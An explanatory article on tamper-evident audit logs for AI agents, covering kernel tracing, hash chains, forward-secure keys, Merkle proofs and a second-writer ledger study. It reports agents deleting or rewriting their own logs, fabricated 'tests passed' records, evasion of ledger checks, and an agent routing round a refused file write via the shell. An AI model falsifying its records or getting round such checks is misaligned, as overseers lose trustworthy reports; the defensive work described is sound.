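# Kernel-enforced tamper-evident audit logs for AI agent actions

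## The agent, its runtime and the kernel beneath them

An AI agent is a language model coupled to software that carries out the model's requests, such as reading files, running commands or sending messages. An audit log is a record of these actions that people can examine later to find out, for instance, why a database vanished or whether a coding assistant opened a file of passwords. In most agents, the program that runs the agent also writes this log, so anyone who takes control of the program also controls the log. With a kernel-enforced tamper-evident audit log, the kernel, which is the privileged core of the operating system, observes the agent's actions instead. It attaches a cryptographic seal to each record so that later changes can be detected, and passes the records to storage that the agent cannot reach.

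How much kernel enforcement helps depends on who might tamper with the log. A model that has been tricked is a weak adversary. An administrator is a stronger one, and a machine owner who wants to show auditors a false history is stronger still.

### From a request to its effects

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and after a few edits the model outputs a request to run the test suite. The model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot run the tests itself. It relies on the agent runtime, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools and carries out the tool calls. Some papers call this program the harness. A tool is a function with a fixed set of arguments, such as one that writes a file or runs a shell command.

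*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop step by step. The runtime assembles a list of messages containing standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, relevant memory and the user's request. It sends the list to the model, which may run on the same computer or at a provider. The model returns a structured response. The runtime parses it and finds a tool call, in this case a call to the shell tool with the test command as its argument. The runtime executes the call, appends the output to the list and sends the longer list to the model. The loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches its step limit.

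To run this tool call, the runtime uses the operating system to start a new process (a running program with its own memory), usually a shell. The shell starts the test runner, which may start a dozen workers. These programs open source files, write caches and reports, and perhaps connect to a database or download a package. For each such operation they make a system call, a request to the kernel to open a file, start a process or connect to a network address. One short command can easily cause thousands of system calls. When the tests finish, the test runner prints some lines of output, the runtime copies them into the message list, and the model generates a reply stating that the tests pass.

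Somebody could write a record at six points along this path:

| Point on the path | Who can write a record | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|
| The model returns its response | The model's provider, or a relay between runtime and model | The requested tool call, with no evidence that anything ran |
| The runtime parses the call | The agent runtime | Tool, arguments, any permission decision |
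| A new process starts | The kernel; sometimes the shell, in its own history | Program, arguments, user, parent process |
| The process makes system calls | The kernel | Files opened, connections requested, further processes |
| The effects arrive elsewhere | A remote server, a network proxy | The data that reached it |
| The output returns to the model | The agent runtime | The text that the test runner printed |

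The runtime's records show the purpose of an action, for example that a command was a test run serving the user's request. The kernel's records show what programs asked the operating system to do, but little about why. The two can disagree even when no one is cheating. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three command-line coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They found that Claude Code's tool for stopping a background task reported success and deleted the task from its table while the process kept running. A log built from that table would show the task as finished, while the kernel's process list would show it still running.

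### What agents record today

Most agents keep only the runtime's records. The usual form, according to Pirch and colleagues, is a simple JSON file, a plain-text list of named values, and a malicious tool or skill can overwrite it. (A skill is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with programs of its own.)

Pirch and colleagues tried this on four open-source assistants: OpenClaw, the most popular; IronClaw, a rewrite that puts security first; Nanobot, a minimal version; and NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper around OpenClaw. In the log test, the attacker had no access to the machine and could only send the agent chat messages. Within three attempts, the attacker removed entries from the logs of OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw, but not from Nanobot's. A further test, against a separate security-audit function, succeeded on both agents to which it applied. They also repeated the log test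 on OpenClaw and IronClaw with other language models. Including the original runs, the attack succeeded in seven of eight combinations of agent and model. These results don't measure how often such an attack works, but they show that nothing in the affected agents reliably prevents it.

The researchers judged the outcomes with a monitor inside the Linux kernel rather than relying on the agents' reports, because an agent's later actions can undo the effects of earlier ones. A monitor attached to a single process can miss that process's children, and programs that an agent launches through the container service Docker appear under a different parent process. The researchers extended the monitor to cover both cases.

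Pirch and colleagues left out coding agents because they considered those agents' environments more tightly controlled. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents, and the logging was no better. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI each write their transcripts to files that their own tools can modify. In the mode that skips approval prompts, Claude Code and Codex CLI rewrote their transcripts. Gemini CLI refused, but only because it filters one kind of shell syntax; the file itself was unprotected. When a session resumed, a forged record in the right format reached the model as a user message, in all eight runs for each of the three agents. Li and colleagues do not count this as an exploit, since it requires write access to the user's files. That seems fair for break-ins, but it is still a weakness in an audit log, because the programs an agent starts ordinarily have that access too.

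### The boundary that the processor enforces

A kernel can do better because the processor has two modes, as Arpaci-Dusseau's *Mechanism* (2019), a chapter of an operating systems textbook, explains. Code in kernel mode can do whatever the machine allows, but in user mode the processor blocks privileged operations. If a user-mode program tries to send a command straight to the disk, for example, the processor raises an exception and the operating system will probably kill the program. User space is everything that runs without the kernel's privileges, including the agent runtime, the shell and the test runner.

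To open a file, a user program puts the system call number and its arguments in agreed places and executes a special trap instruction, which raises the privilege level and jumps into the kernel in one step. The program can't choose where in the kernel it lands, because the kernel sets up a table at boot that specifies which routine the processor runs for each kind of trap, and the instruction that sets up this table is privileged. The routine looks up the call number, checks the arguments, carries out or refuses the request, and returns to the program while lowering the privilege level.

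Code in the kernel can therefore record a request without the program's cooperation. A program in user mode cannot reach the disk without going through the kernel, and it cannot rewrite the kernel's memory unless it finds a flaw or holds special rights. However, computation inside a process's own memory involves no system call, so the kernel cannot record it this way. Once a program has mapped a file into its memory, it can also read the contents without a new system call for each access, so the kernel can record that the program mapped the file but not which lines it read.

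The kernel lets an ordinary user's process change only the files that user has permission to change. An agent normally runs as the developer who started it, as do the test runner and any hostile code in a package that the tests load. The test runner and the hostile code therefore have the same permission to write to the transcript file as the agent's runtime.

The Linux manual's *capabilities(7)* page explains that processes run by root, the administrator's account, traditionally bypass all of the kernel's permission checks. Linux has since divided this power into units called capabilities, several of which directly affect logs. One overrides file permissions, another turns kernel auditing on and off, and a third sets the system clock. A fourth allows a process to set or clear a file's append-only flag, which lets programs add to the file but not change its existing contents.

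Root's programs still run in user mode and enter the kernel through the same traps as other programs, but the kernel gives them more permissions. One of these, the capability CAP_SYS_MODULE, lets a process load kernel modules, which are new code that runs in kernel mode. Unless the machine restricts module loading, root can use it to run its own code in the kernel.

### What has to work for the log to count

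The trusted computing base is everything that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines it as all the protection mechanisms, "including hardware, firmware, and software", that enforce a security policy.

The set of components that must be trusted depends on the claim. If the record of the test run sits in the runtime's JSON file, the claim that nobody has altered it depends on the hardware, the kernel, the runtime and every program that ran under the same user, including downloaded packages. If the kernel writes and seals the record, the claim depends on the hardware, the kernel and the sealing code. Moving the log into the kernel, which already had to be trusted, adds some code to the set but removes the runtime and all its tools, which are the parts most exposed to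 hostile text and third-party code. That still leaves a lot of software to trust. Even the purpose-built kernel in *Governed MCP* (2026), a research system that checks agents' tool calls, has about 194,000 lines of code.

That one is a kernel in the strict sense and runs directly on the hardware. Many agent projects use the word for an ordinary program in user space. Pirch and colleagues give the agent runtime the role of the kernel, by analogy. Li and colleagues place the agent "at ring 0", the most privileged level on common processors, to make the point that nothing inside an agent separates trusted from untrusted input, but the agents they tested are user-space programs. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit has a component called Agent OS, which *AgentKernel* (2026) describes as a policy engine inside the agent's own process. PunkGo, the "sovereignty kernel" of *Right to History* (2026),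 also runs in user space. These metaphors are harmless, but the word alone doesn't show how privileged the code is. That depends on which processor mode it runs in and, in user mode, whose account it runs under.

### Integrity, completeness and two kinds of protection

A log has integrity if the records supplied are unchanged since they were written. It is complete if every action in scope has a record. Suppose the log of the test run holds forty entries, and an auditor can prove that they are unchanged. The log has integrity. But if the test runner also deleted a folder and nothing recorded it, the log is incomplete, and checking the forty entries will not reveal the deletion.

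In experiments by Li and colleagues, this happened without an attacker. Gemini CLI's file tool refuses to write outside the project folder. In four of five runs, the tool refused the model's write, and the model then wrote the file through the shell. A log kept by the file tool would have been accurate but would have shown only the refused write.

Tamper-evident and tamper-proof are also easy to confuse. A tamper-evident log makes changes detectable but doesn't prevent them, so an attacker can still destroy records. A bound notebook with numbered pages is tamper-evident because anyone can see if page 12 has been torn out. A tamper-proof log is one that nobody can change at all. A disc that the hardware can write only once comes close, provided nobody swaps the disc.

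In 1972 James Anderson set out criteria for a reference monitor, the component that checks every access to a resource, and Li and colleagues apply them to agents. One criterion is that the monitor be tamper-proof, which here means only that the programs it governs cannot modify it. A log kept by the kernel can be tamper-proof in this sense against the agent, but at best tamper-evident against root.

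### Five attackers

So a claim about a log means little unless it specifies an attacker. Five attackers, listed here in order of power, are enough to sort the designs.

The *misled model* has taken in text that steers it, such as instructions hidden in a web page, but it can act only by requesting tool calls through an intact runtime. If the log is a plain file, the model can request a call that deletes entries, as the chat messages to OpenClaw showed. This attacker's power depends on the tools the runtime offers. With an unconfined shell, the model can run any program with the user's rights, which makes it almost as powerful as an attacker who has taken over the runtime.

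With a *compromised runtime*, the attacker can run any code with the runtime's ordinary user rights, perhaps because the developer installed a malicious skill. The attacker can make the runtime leave an action out of the log, or write "ran the test suite" while it runs something else, so they don't need to alter old records.

The *root attacker* has full administrative rights in user space but does not control the kernel's code. This attacker can rewrite logs that the kernel helped produce. *Right to History* points out that auditd, the program that stores Linux's kernel audit records, keeps them in plain-text files that root can silently edit.

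The *kernel attacker* can read and change the kernel's memory and code. A kernel under this attacker's control can open a file normally and drop the record of it before the record is sealed.

The *dishonest operator* owns the machine and wants to show an auditor a false history. This operator already controls which kernel boots and which files the auditor receives, so they don't need to break in. They can run the agent twice, have it misbehave in only one run, and hand over the log of the other, in which every record is genuine.

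## How hash chains, Merkle trees and changing keys reveal alterations

Nearly every tamper-evident log relies on a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. There are more possible inputs than hashes, so some inputs must share a hash, but nobody knows a practical way to find two that do for SHA-256. Nor can anyone recover an input from its hash except by guessing it.

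A person who keeps the hash of a log file can later check whether the file has changed, without keeping a copy of it. The hash doesn't show who computed it, though, because the function uses no secret. An attacker who edits the file can compute the new hash as easily as the owner computed the old one.

### A chain that anyone can rebuild

Hashing the whole file again after every new record would be wasteful. In a hash chain, each hash covers only the new entry and the hash before it:

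`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)`

Here `e_i` is the i-th entry, `H` is the hash function, and `||` joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value, such as 32 zero bytes. Each hash is an input to the next, so the latest hash depends on every entry and on their order. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which presents a system for sealing records of agent runs, credits the idea to Haber and Stornetta, who devised it around 1991 for time-stamping documents. A service that chains its documents this way cannot insert a backdated document without changing every later hash.

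Suppose an agent's log has 10,000 entries, and entry 4,000 records that the agent deleted a folder. An attacker with write access changes "deleted" to "listed". If they change nothing else, a verifier who recomputes the chain will get an `h_4000` that differs from the stored one and detect the edit. But the attacker can also replace the stored `h_4000` and recompute every later hash through `h_10000`, and the chain will then verify. This takes 6,001 hashes, or a few milliseconds on an ordinary laptop that computes roughly a million short hashes a second.

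However, the attacker cannot reproduce the old `h_10000`. If an auditor saved that 32-byte hash before the edit, the forged chain won't match it. A saved copy of `h_7000` would also expose the edit to entry 4,000, though not an edit to entry 8,000. With the chain, protecting one hash is therefore enough to reveal changes to any of the 10,000 entries. One way to protect the hash is to keep it out of the attacker's reach, as a witness outside the operator's control does when it stores checkpoints (saved copies of the log's length and latest hash). The other way is to add a secret.

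### Tags, and why one key is not enough

A tag is a short value that a program computes from a record and a secret key. Nobody without the key can produce the right tag for a new record, however many genuine tags they have seen. Suppose the logger stores a tag for each chain hash, `t_i = MAC(K, h_i)`, where `MAC` is the tagging function and `K` is the key. Without `K`, the attacker can still recompute the 6,001 hashes but not their tags.

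This works only while the key stays secret, and the key has to be on the machine because the logger needs it for every new entry. An attacker who takes over the logging program, or who becomes root and reads the program's memory, gets the key. The attacker can then edit any entry, however old, and recompute all the tags. *Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data*, a thesis, states that standard cryptographic tools cannot protect a log on a standalone machine once the key is exposed. Logging schemes typically use a sequence of keys instead, in which computing an earlier key from a later one is impractical.

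### Erasing each key after use

The simplest such sequence uses the hash function again:

`K_(i+1) = H(K_i)`

The logger tags entry `i` with `K_i`, hashes `K_i` to get the next key, and overwrites `K_i`. Recovering an earlier key would require inverting the hash function. The auditor, or a trusted machine acting on their behalf, keeps a copy of the starting key `K_1` and can derive all the others from it.

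The property is called forward security: stealing today's key does not let the thief forge records sealed with earlier keys. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008), Ma and Tsudik credit Bellare and Yee with first defining it for audit logs. Bellare and Yee give their full treatment in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001), the first version of which dates from 1998.

Many later systems build on the design in Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, which also has a journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). An untrusted machine writes the log and only occasionally contacts a trusted one, which holds the starting key. For each entry, the untrusted machine encrypts the data with a key derived from the current key `K_i`, extends a hash chain with the encrypted entry, tags the new chain hash with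 `K_i`, and then replaces `K_i`. The encryption prevents a thief from reading old entries. Because the chain covers the encrypted form, someone without permission to read the entries can still check that the chain is intact.

Which entries stay protected after a key is stolen depends on when the theft happens. If the attacker takes over after the logger has written entry 7,000 and replaced the key, they find `K_7001`. The keys for entries 1 to 7,000 are no longer on the machine, so the attacker cannot alter those entries and give them matching tags. They can write whatever they like with valid tags from entry 7,001 onwards. If they arrive slightly earlier, while `K_7000` is still in memory, they can forge entry 7,000 too, as Schneier and Kelsey note. An action whose record is still waiting for its tag has no protection. In designs that change the key less often, the attacker can forge every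 entry since the last change. With a new key after every 100 entries, a theft after entry 7,050 exposes the latest 50.

The machine must erase old keys beyond recovery. Schneier and Kelsey assume that it can erase its short-term memory this way, but on a real computer, a copy of `K_3000` might survive in a crash dump or a saved virtual machine image. Anyone who finds that copy can rewrite everything from entry 3,000 on.

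To check an entry far into the log, auditors must derive its key from the starting key, one hash at a time. This can take millions of hashes when the key changes often, according to *Even More Practical Secure Logging*, which proposes a tree-based way of generating keys to reduce the work.

The auditor should check every tag, because a valid last tag does not rule out earlier alterations. The last chain hash depends on all the entries, and Schneier and Kelsey have their verifiers check only the tag on that hash. Ma and Tsudik describe how this fails. The attacker who holds `K_7001` edits entry 4,000 and recomputes the hashes. The stored tags from 4,000 to 7,000 are now wrong, and the attacker cannot correct them, but they can write an entry 7,001 with a valid tag. A verifier who checks only the last tag accepts the log, while one who checks every tag finds a mismatch at entry 4,000. Checking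 only the last tag is safe only if that tag dates from before the theft, which the verifier normally can't know.

### Cutting off the end

The traces of a break-in are probably in the last few dozen entries, and the easiest way for an intruder to hide them is to delete those entries. Removing the newest entries is called truncation. If an attacker removes entries 6,901 to 7,000, the remaining 6,900 still form an unbroken chain, and each has a genuine tag. The chain doesn't reveal the deletion because each hash depends only on that entry and the ones before it, so nothing in entry 6,900 shows that entry 6,901 ever existed.

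The attacker can't delete entries from the middle this way, because the next entry's hash would no longer match. They also can't add to the shortened log, because a new entry 6,901 would need `K_6901`, which the logger has erased.

Schneier and Kelsey expected the trusted machine to notice missing entries at its next contact with the logger. In their design, the logger ends a log with a closing record and then erases the last key, so an attacker cannot produce a valid closing record earlier in the log. Ma and Tsudik object that while the log is still open, the trusted machine doesn't know how many entries to expect. If a finished log has no closing record, that suggests someone removed entries, though a power cut leaves the same gap. An auditor who checks while the agent is still running, which is the usual case for an agent that runs day and night, expects no closing record and can't tell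 a log cut to 6,900 entries from one that has only reached that length.

If the logger wrote entries at a fixed rate, the auditor could calculate how many there should be from the elapsed time. Ma and Tsudik reject this as wasteful, since events come in bursts. Their logger instead combines each new tag into one running value, then erases the individual tag. An attacker who arrives after entry 7,000 finds a single value covering all 7,000 entries. To cut off the last hundred, they would need the value from after entry 6,900, which they cannot compute without the tags they want to remove. They can leave the running value intact or start a new one, which the verifier will reject.

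This also saves storage, because the older design adds a hash and a tag to every entry, which take up 64 bytes at ordinary lengths. But the auditor must now process the whole log to check one entry. Keeping the individual tags as well would avoid this, but the combining function is public, so an attacker could use the saved tags to build a valid running value for a shorter log. Ma and Tsudik extended their schemes to prevent this attack.

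None of these measures stops a dishonest operator from saving an image of the whole machine at entry 6,900, including its key and running value, and restoring it later. The entries in the restored log are genuine, but any written after entry 6,900 are gone. Only an outsider who has seen a later entry or hash can show that anything is missing.

### Who can check and who can forge

A verifier checks a tag by recomputing it with the key the logger used, so anyone who can check a tag can also make one for a false entry. If an operator and an auditor both have `K_1` and produce different versions of entry 4,000, each with a valid tag, a third party can't tell which version is forged.

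Schneier and Kelsey avoid the problem by keeping the starting key on the trusted machine, which checks tags for verifiers so that they never see the key. That machine must be online whenever somebody wants to verify the log. Ma and Tsudik have the logger keep two running values with different starting keys. Ordinary verifiers get one key and the trusted machine keeps the other, so a verifier who tampers with the log cannot update the second value to match.

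With digital signatures, the logger and the verifier don't need to share a secret key. The logger signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to create new signatures. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) applied this to forward-secure logs, so that someone can verify a log without being able to write one. The private key still has to change over time because an attacker could steal it.

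Signatures take more computing time than tags. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 paper, *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, describes a prototype that handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core when it signed after each event, and 10,500 when the signing was moved elsewhere. Signing therefore took about five sixths of the time. Processors are faster now, but the difference still matters when one test run causes thousands of system calls. Nitro, which seals records inside the kernel, uses tags. A logger can also sign once per batch, but the latest entries then stay unsigned until the batch is signed.

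A valid signature shows only that someone with the key signed the content. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that whoever holds NovaFabric's signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

### Short proofs from a tree

To prove that entry 4,000 belongs to a chain with a known last hash, the logger must supply everything from that entry to the end. A Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose single root commits to every entry, makes the proof much shorter. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013; RFC 6962) specifies such a tree for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. The IETF, the internet standards body, has since issued version 2.0, which also has both kinds of proof described here.

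The logger first hashes every entry into a leaf, `L_i = H(0x00 || e_i)`. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, `H(0x01 || left || right)`, until one is left. Eight entries give this tree:

```
                  R8
              /        \
          N1-4          N5-8
         /    \        /    \
      N1-2   N3-4   N5-6   N7-8
      /  \   /  \   /  \   /  \
     L1  L2 L3  L4 L5  L6 L7  L8
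```

`N3-4`, for example, covers entries 3 and 4, and the root `R8` covers all eight. If the total number of entries isn't a power of two, the number in the left branch is the largest power of two below the total, and the right branch holds the rest.

The extra byte, `0x00` for leaves and `0x01` for inner nodes, prevents a simple forgery. Without it, an entry made by joining `L1` and `L2` would hash to `N1-2`. Four such fake entries would give the same root as the eight real ones, so the root would no longer determine what the log contains.

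An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry belongs to the log with a given root. Suppose an auditor holds `R8` and wants to check entry 3. The logger sends the entry, its position and three hashes, `L4`, `N1-2` and `N5-8`. The auditor then computes:

```
L3   = H(0x00 || e_3)
N3-4 = H(0x01 || L3   || L4)
N1-4 = H(0x01 || N1-2 || N3-4)
R8   = H(0x01 || N1-4 || N5-8)
```

If the result matches the root the auditor holds, entry 3 is in the log. If the logger had altered the entry, it would have to break the hash function to find other hashes that lead to the same root. The auditor never sees the other seven entries, and the proof needs no signature.

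A *consistency proof* shows that a longer log extends a shorter one without changing it. Say the auditor saved the root `R6` when the log had six entries, and the logger now presents `R8`. The logger sends `N1-4`, `N5-6` and `N7-8`, and the auditor computes:

```
R6   = H(0x01 || N1-4 || N5-6)
N5-8 = H(0x01 || N5-6 || N7-8)
R8   = H(0x01 || N1-4 || N5-8)
```

The first line must produce the saved root, and the last line must produce the new one. Both lines use the same `N1-4` and `N5-6`, which together fix the first six entries. If somebody had edited entry 3 after the first root was saved, no single pair of values could produce both roots. A logger that has truncated the log to five entries also can't prove that it extends a six-entry log. But an auditor who holds only `R6` won't notice if entries 7 and 8 disappear before anyone outside saves a root that covers them.

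An inclusion proof contains one hash for each level between the leaf and the root. For 10,000 entries that is at most 14 hashes, because 10,000 is between 2^13 (8,192) and 2^14 (16,384). Fourteen hashes of 32 bytes make 448 bytes, the size that *Right to History* reports for PunkGo's log of 10,000 agent actions. Because the tree is unbalanced, the first 8,192 entries need 14 hashes, while the last 16 need only eight. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash than the longest inclusion proof, which makes 15 hashes or 480 bytes. Doubling the log adds one hash to each limit.

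These checks depend on where the auditor got the Merkle root. The tree contains no secret, so an attacker who can rewrite the stored entries can also rebuild the tree over them, just as with the plain chain. *Right to History* says that someone with root access to its own system can stop the program, edit the storage and reconstruct the tree.

Crosby and Wallach accept this and design for a logger that nobody ever trusts. Each time a program adds an event, the logger returns a signed root, which the program immediately passes on to auditors. The auditors require consistency proofs between the roots they collect. If they compare roots, a logger that has shown them different versions of history cannot supply a proof connecting those versions. At least one auditor must be honest, and auditors must do the checks, because the logger can freely falsify the entries under any root that will predictably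 go unaudited.

Schneier and Kelsey, by contrast, assume that the logger is trustworthy until someone breaks in, and the changing keys protect the entries written before then. This assumption fits an attacker who gains root on Tuesday and wants to rewrite Monday's entries, but not an operator who was already dishonest on Monday. Against that operator, the auditor needs roots or hashes that left the machine on Monday, and even those cannot show that the entries were true when the operator wrote them.

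### What a chain and a tree cost

| | Hash chain | Merkle tree |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an entry to a log of n | One hash | At most about log2(n) hashes |
| Proving that one entry is in the log | Everything from that entry to the end | At most about log2(n) hashes |
| Proving that a log extends an earlier one | Every entry added since | At most about log2(n) hashes |
| Proof for entry 4,000 of 10,000 | 6,000 later entries, or their hashes (about 192 kB) | 14 hashes (448 bytes) |

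The gap widens as logs grow. For a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million, Crosby and Wallach put the proof at about 800 MB with a chain and 3,100 bytes with their prototype. The chain's only advantage is that appending events takes less work. They call this advantage fleeting because the log has to be audited, and each audit takes far more work with a chain. They make an exception for low volumes and for auditors who already receive every event and so gain little from short proofs.

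A tree can also help an auditor find, for example, every entry that records a deletion and check that the logger hasn't left one out. In an extension by Crosby and Wallach, the program that submits an event can flag it, and each inner node has the flag set if either of its children does. The hashes cover the flags. The logger answers a search by returning the flagged entries with the branches leading to them, and only the top node of every other branch, with its flag off. The auditor can then confirm that the skipped branches contain no flagged entries. The search still can't find a deletion that was never logged or was logged without its flag.

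A chain with changing keys is usually better for sealing records on the agent's own machine, because the work per record is small and constant. A tree suits a central store where several auditors ask about individual actions. The two are easy to combine. The machine can chain and tag each record as it writes it, and the store can build a tree over the records it receives.

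## Logs written in user space, by the runtime or by a separate process

Hash chains, tags and Merkle trees protect a record only after the logger seals it. Before then, the program that writes the log can put anything in the record, so an attacker who controls the runtime can falsify its log without breaking any cryptography.

Suppose the model asks to run a suite of forty tests, three of which fail. A compromised runtime can omit the call from its log, log the call but change the output to show all forty tests passing, or skip the tests and fabricate an entry. A verifier who recomputes the chain will find every hash correct, because the runtime computed the hashes from the false entries. Key changes and outside witnesses don't help, because the entries were already false when the runtime sealed them.

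### Sixteen frameworks without an outside check

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched the source code of sixteen open-source agent frameworks for a record that an outsider can check without trusting the runtime. The sample includes Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, but not Claude Code, because its source code isn't public.

None of the sixteen frameworks keeps such a record, nor did any of the older versions searched. Three keep a log that the runtime only appends to, and one of these, deepseek-harness, adds a checksum that the runtime computes itself. The other thirteen have nothing similar.

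Claude Sonnet 5, a language model, read and judged each framework three times and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A DeepSeek model then repeated the audit and agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts, differing only on aider, a coding assistant, to which it gave partial credit. Two people re-judged 33 of the audit's other verdicts and agreed with 26, just short of the 80% minimum the researchers had set in advance. None of those 33 concerned outside checking, so the result rests mainly on the two models and the lines they quoted. Still, an externally checkable log would be conspicuous, so it seems unlikely that both models missed one.

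### False records that verify, and gaps that nobody made

To test the seal directly, Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider's own record and modified the one routine that saves the model's replies. In 14 runs, the modified program left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model had not written, which claimed that the whole test suite had been rerun and had passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs. Anyone who knows how a hash chain works would expect this, but the experiment gave the researchers 28 records with known falsehoods on which to try other checks.

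SWE-agent, a widely used research system for fixing bugs, left tool calls out of its saved record even though no one was attacking it. It accepts one tool call per model reply. If a reply contains more than one, SWE-agent rejects it and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. The record was missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. In total, 37 of the 412 calls were missing. The model had sent 21 of these together with other calls, 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, and two remain unexplained.

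A rejected call never ran, so an investigator who only wants to know what changed on the machine loses little. But the record looks complete and orderly, so it would mislead an investigator who wants to know what the model tried to do. Among 365 unaltered records from several frameworks, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

### What a careful reader notices

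Dai and colleagues tested whether someone who reads the whole record closely can tell that something is wrong. They used five runtimes: aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and its smaller relative mini-swe-agent. Each runtime worked on fourteen programming tasks twice, for at most seven minutes per run. The first 140 runs used Claude Sonnet 5, another 140 used DeepSeek V4, and 84 more used GPT-5.5 on three of the runtimes.

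Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V4 Pro then read the records of the first 140 runs. With each record, they also received the failing test's output from before the run and the final changes to the code, neither of which the runtime had written. They identified the fault in the code in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs respectively, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code.

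The models were much worse at judging their own evidence. Each model had to quote the passages it relied on, and a mechanical rule traced each quotation to its author. The rule counted any passage the agent hadn't written as corroborated, which is generous because it includes tool output that the runtime itself had saved. By this measure, 69% of Claude's citations were corroborated, 41% of Gemini's and 48% of DeepSeek's, while the models put the shares at 87%, 96% and 94%. Only 16 to 22% of their citations led to text from outside the runtime, all of it in the two added documents. Those documents show the fault and the final state of the code, but not what happened in between.

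The researchers also altered 115 records in one place each, by removing, changing or adding a passage. They revised the script that made the alterations five times, until a Claude model that saw both versions side by side could no longer reliably pick out the altered one. (A DeepSeek model still managed it for 61% of the pairs, a little better than guessing.) Each reader saw one copy at a time and had to say whether someone had altered it:

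| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, majority of three per copy | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's high score overstates its usefulness, because the model also flagged two in five clean records as altered. An auditor who relied on it would spend much of their time checking unaltered logs.

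Stronger models now exist and would probably notice more inconsistencies, but some omissions leave none. When the researchers asked whether the aider records were faithful, neither Claude nor DeepSeek could tell the honest records from those with a missing reply. Claude called 5 of 13 honest records unfaithful and 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, while DeepSeek called 11 of 14 and 8 of 14 unfaithful.

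The invented paragraph was easier to detect. Claude flagged it in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11, presumably because it mentioned a test run whose output appeared nowhere. A more careful forger would invent the output too. Detection also depended on the question. When asked only what had happened in the run, Claude repeated the invented paragraph as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

### A second account, kept by the sandbox

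A reader can check a record better by comparing it with another account of the same actions. Dai and colleagues call the source of that other account a second writer, meaning a recorder that the audited program doesn't control. They place it at two points that every runtime must pass through, where it contacts the model and where it acts on the machine.

All traffic to and from the model passes through a proxy, a relay program that logs each request and reply. The sandbox logs every process that starts and every file that changes, taking the process events from strace, a Linux tool that lists a running program's system calls. In later runs, the sandbox also logged each process's exit code, the number a program returns to report success or failure. Another small program copies the runtime's own record as the runtime writes it, so comparing the file with the copy reveals any later edit.

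The sandbox's ledger is a database table, and the accounts that write to it can insert rows but cannot change or delete them. Each row contains the hash of the previous row from the same writer, and a public timestamping service dates the latest hash. The system call information comes from the kernel through strace, but ordinary user-space programs collect, hash and store it.

A program then compares the ledger with the runtime's record. It splits both into units, each of which is one piece of model text, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output. The runtime omitted any unit that appears only in the ledger, and fabricated or rewrote any unit that appears only in the record. Each record format needs its own splitting rule of 15 to 26 lines of code, and some need a short list of exemptions for text that a runtime legitimately writes itself. The rest of the mechanism takes about 230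 lines.

### How well the comparison works

On the 28 aider runs with known falsehoods, the comparison reported every one.

The runs with GPT-5.5 are a fairer test, because the researchers fixed all rules and exemptions before the first run. The comparison reported 64 of 66 alterations: all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. The search for fabricated or rewritten text raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records. The search for omissions flagged 15 of them, but for tool calls that SWE-agent had really lost. To test whether the check was too lax, the researchers compared clean records with the ledger of a different run, and it flagged all 199. They later added 56 runs with cline and opencode under the same rules. The comparison reported 52 of 56 alterations and again flagged no clean records.

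In an earlier round on the DeepSeek runs, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exemptions named in advance, it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Most of these false alarms occurred because a run's final tool output never goes back to the model and so never passes through the proxy. With exemptions added afterwards, one clean record remained flagged. Anyone who runs such a comparison should expect to adjust the exemptions whenever a runtime changes its record format.

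The researchers also had a model attack the checks. It received the rules, the exemptions and the ledger's contents, and in each of two rounds it had to add one fabrication to each of 50 records. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed. The 35 attempts that copied a genuine passage from elsewhere in the record succeeded, because the check tested only whether the ledger contained the passage. An attacker could use this to repeat a real "all tests pass" after a change that broke the tests. In a stricter version, each passage in the ledger can support only one entry. After a further repair, that version caught all 50 attempts from the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean cline records.

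In the hardest case, the runtime gives false output to the model as well as to the record. Dai and colleagues tested this in 14 runs by modifying mini-swe-agent to replace a failing test's output with a passing one before it reached either. The proxy logged the false output that the runtime sent, so its ledger agreed with the record, and a log of the traffic alone would have confirmed the false result. In 11 of the runs a test did fail, and comparing the test process's exit code with the record caught all 11, with no false alarms in 14 unmodified runs. This is the study's most useful result for anyone deciding whether to monitor the operating system as well as the model's traffic.

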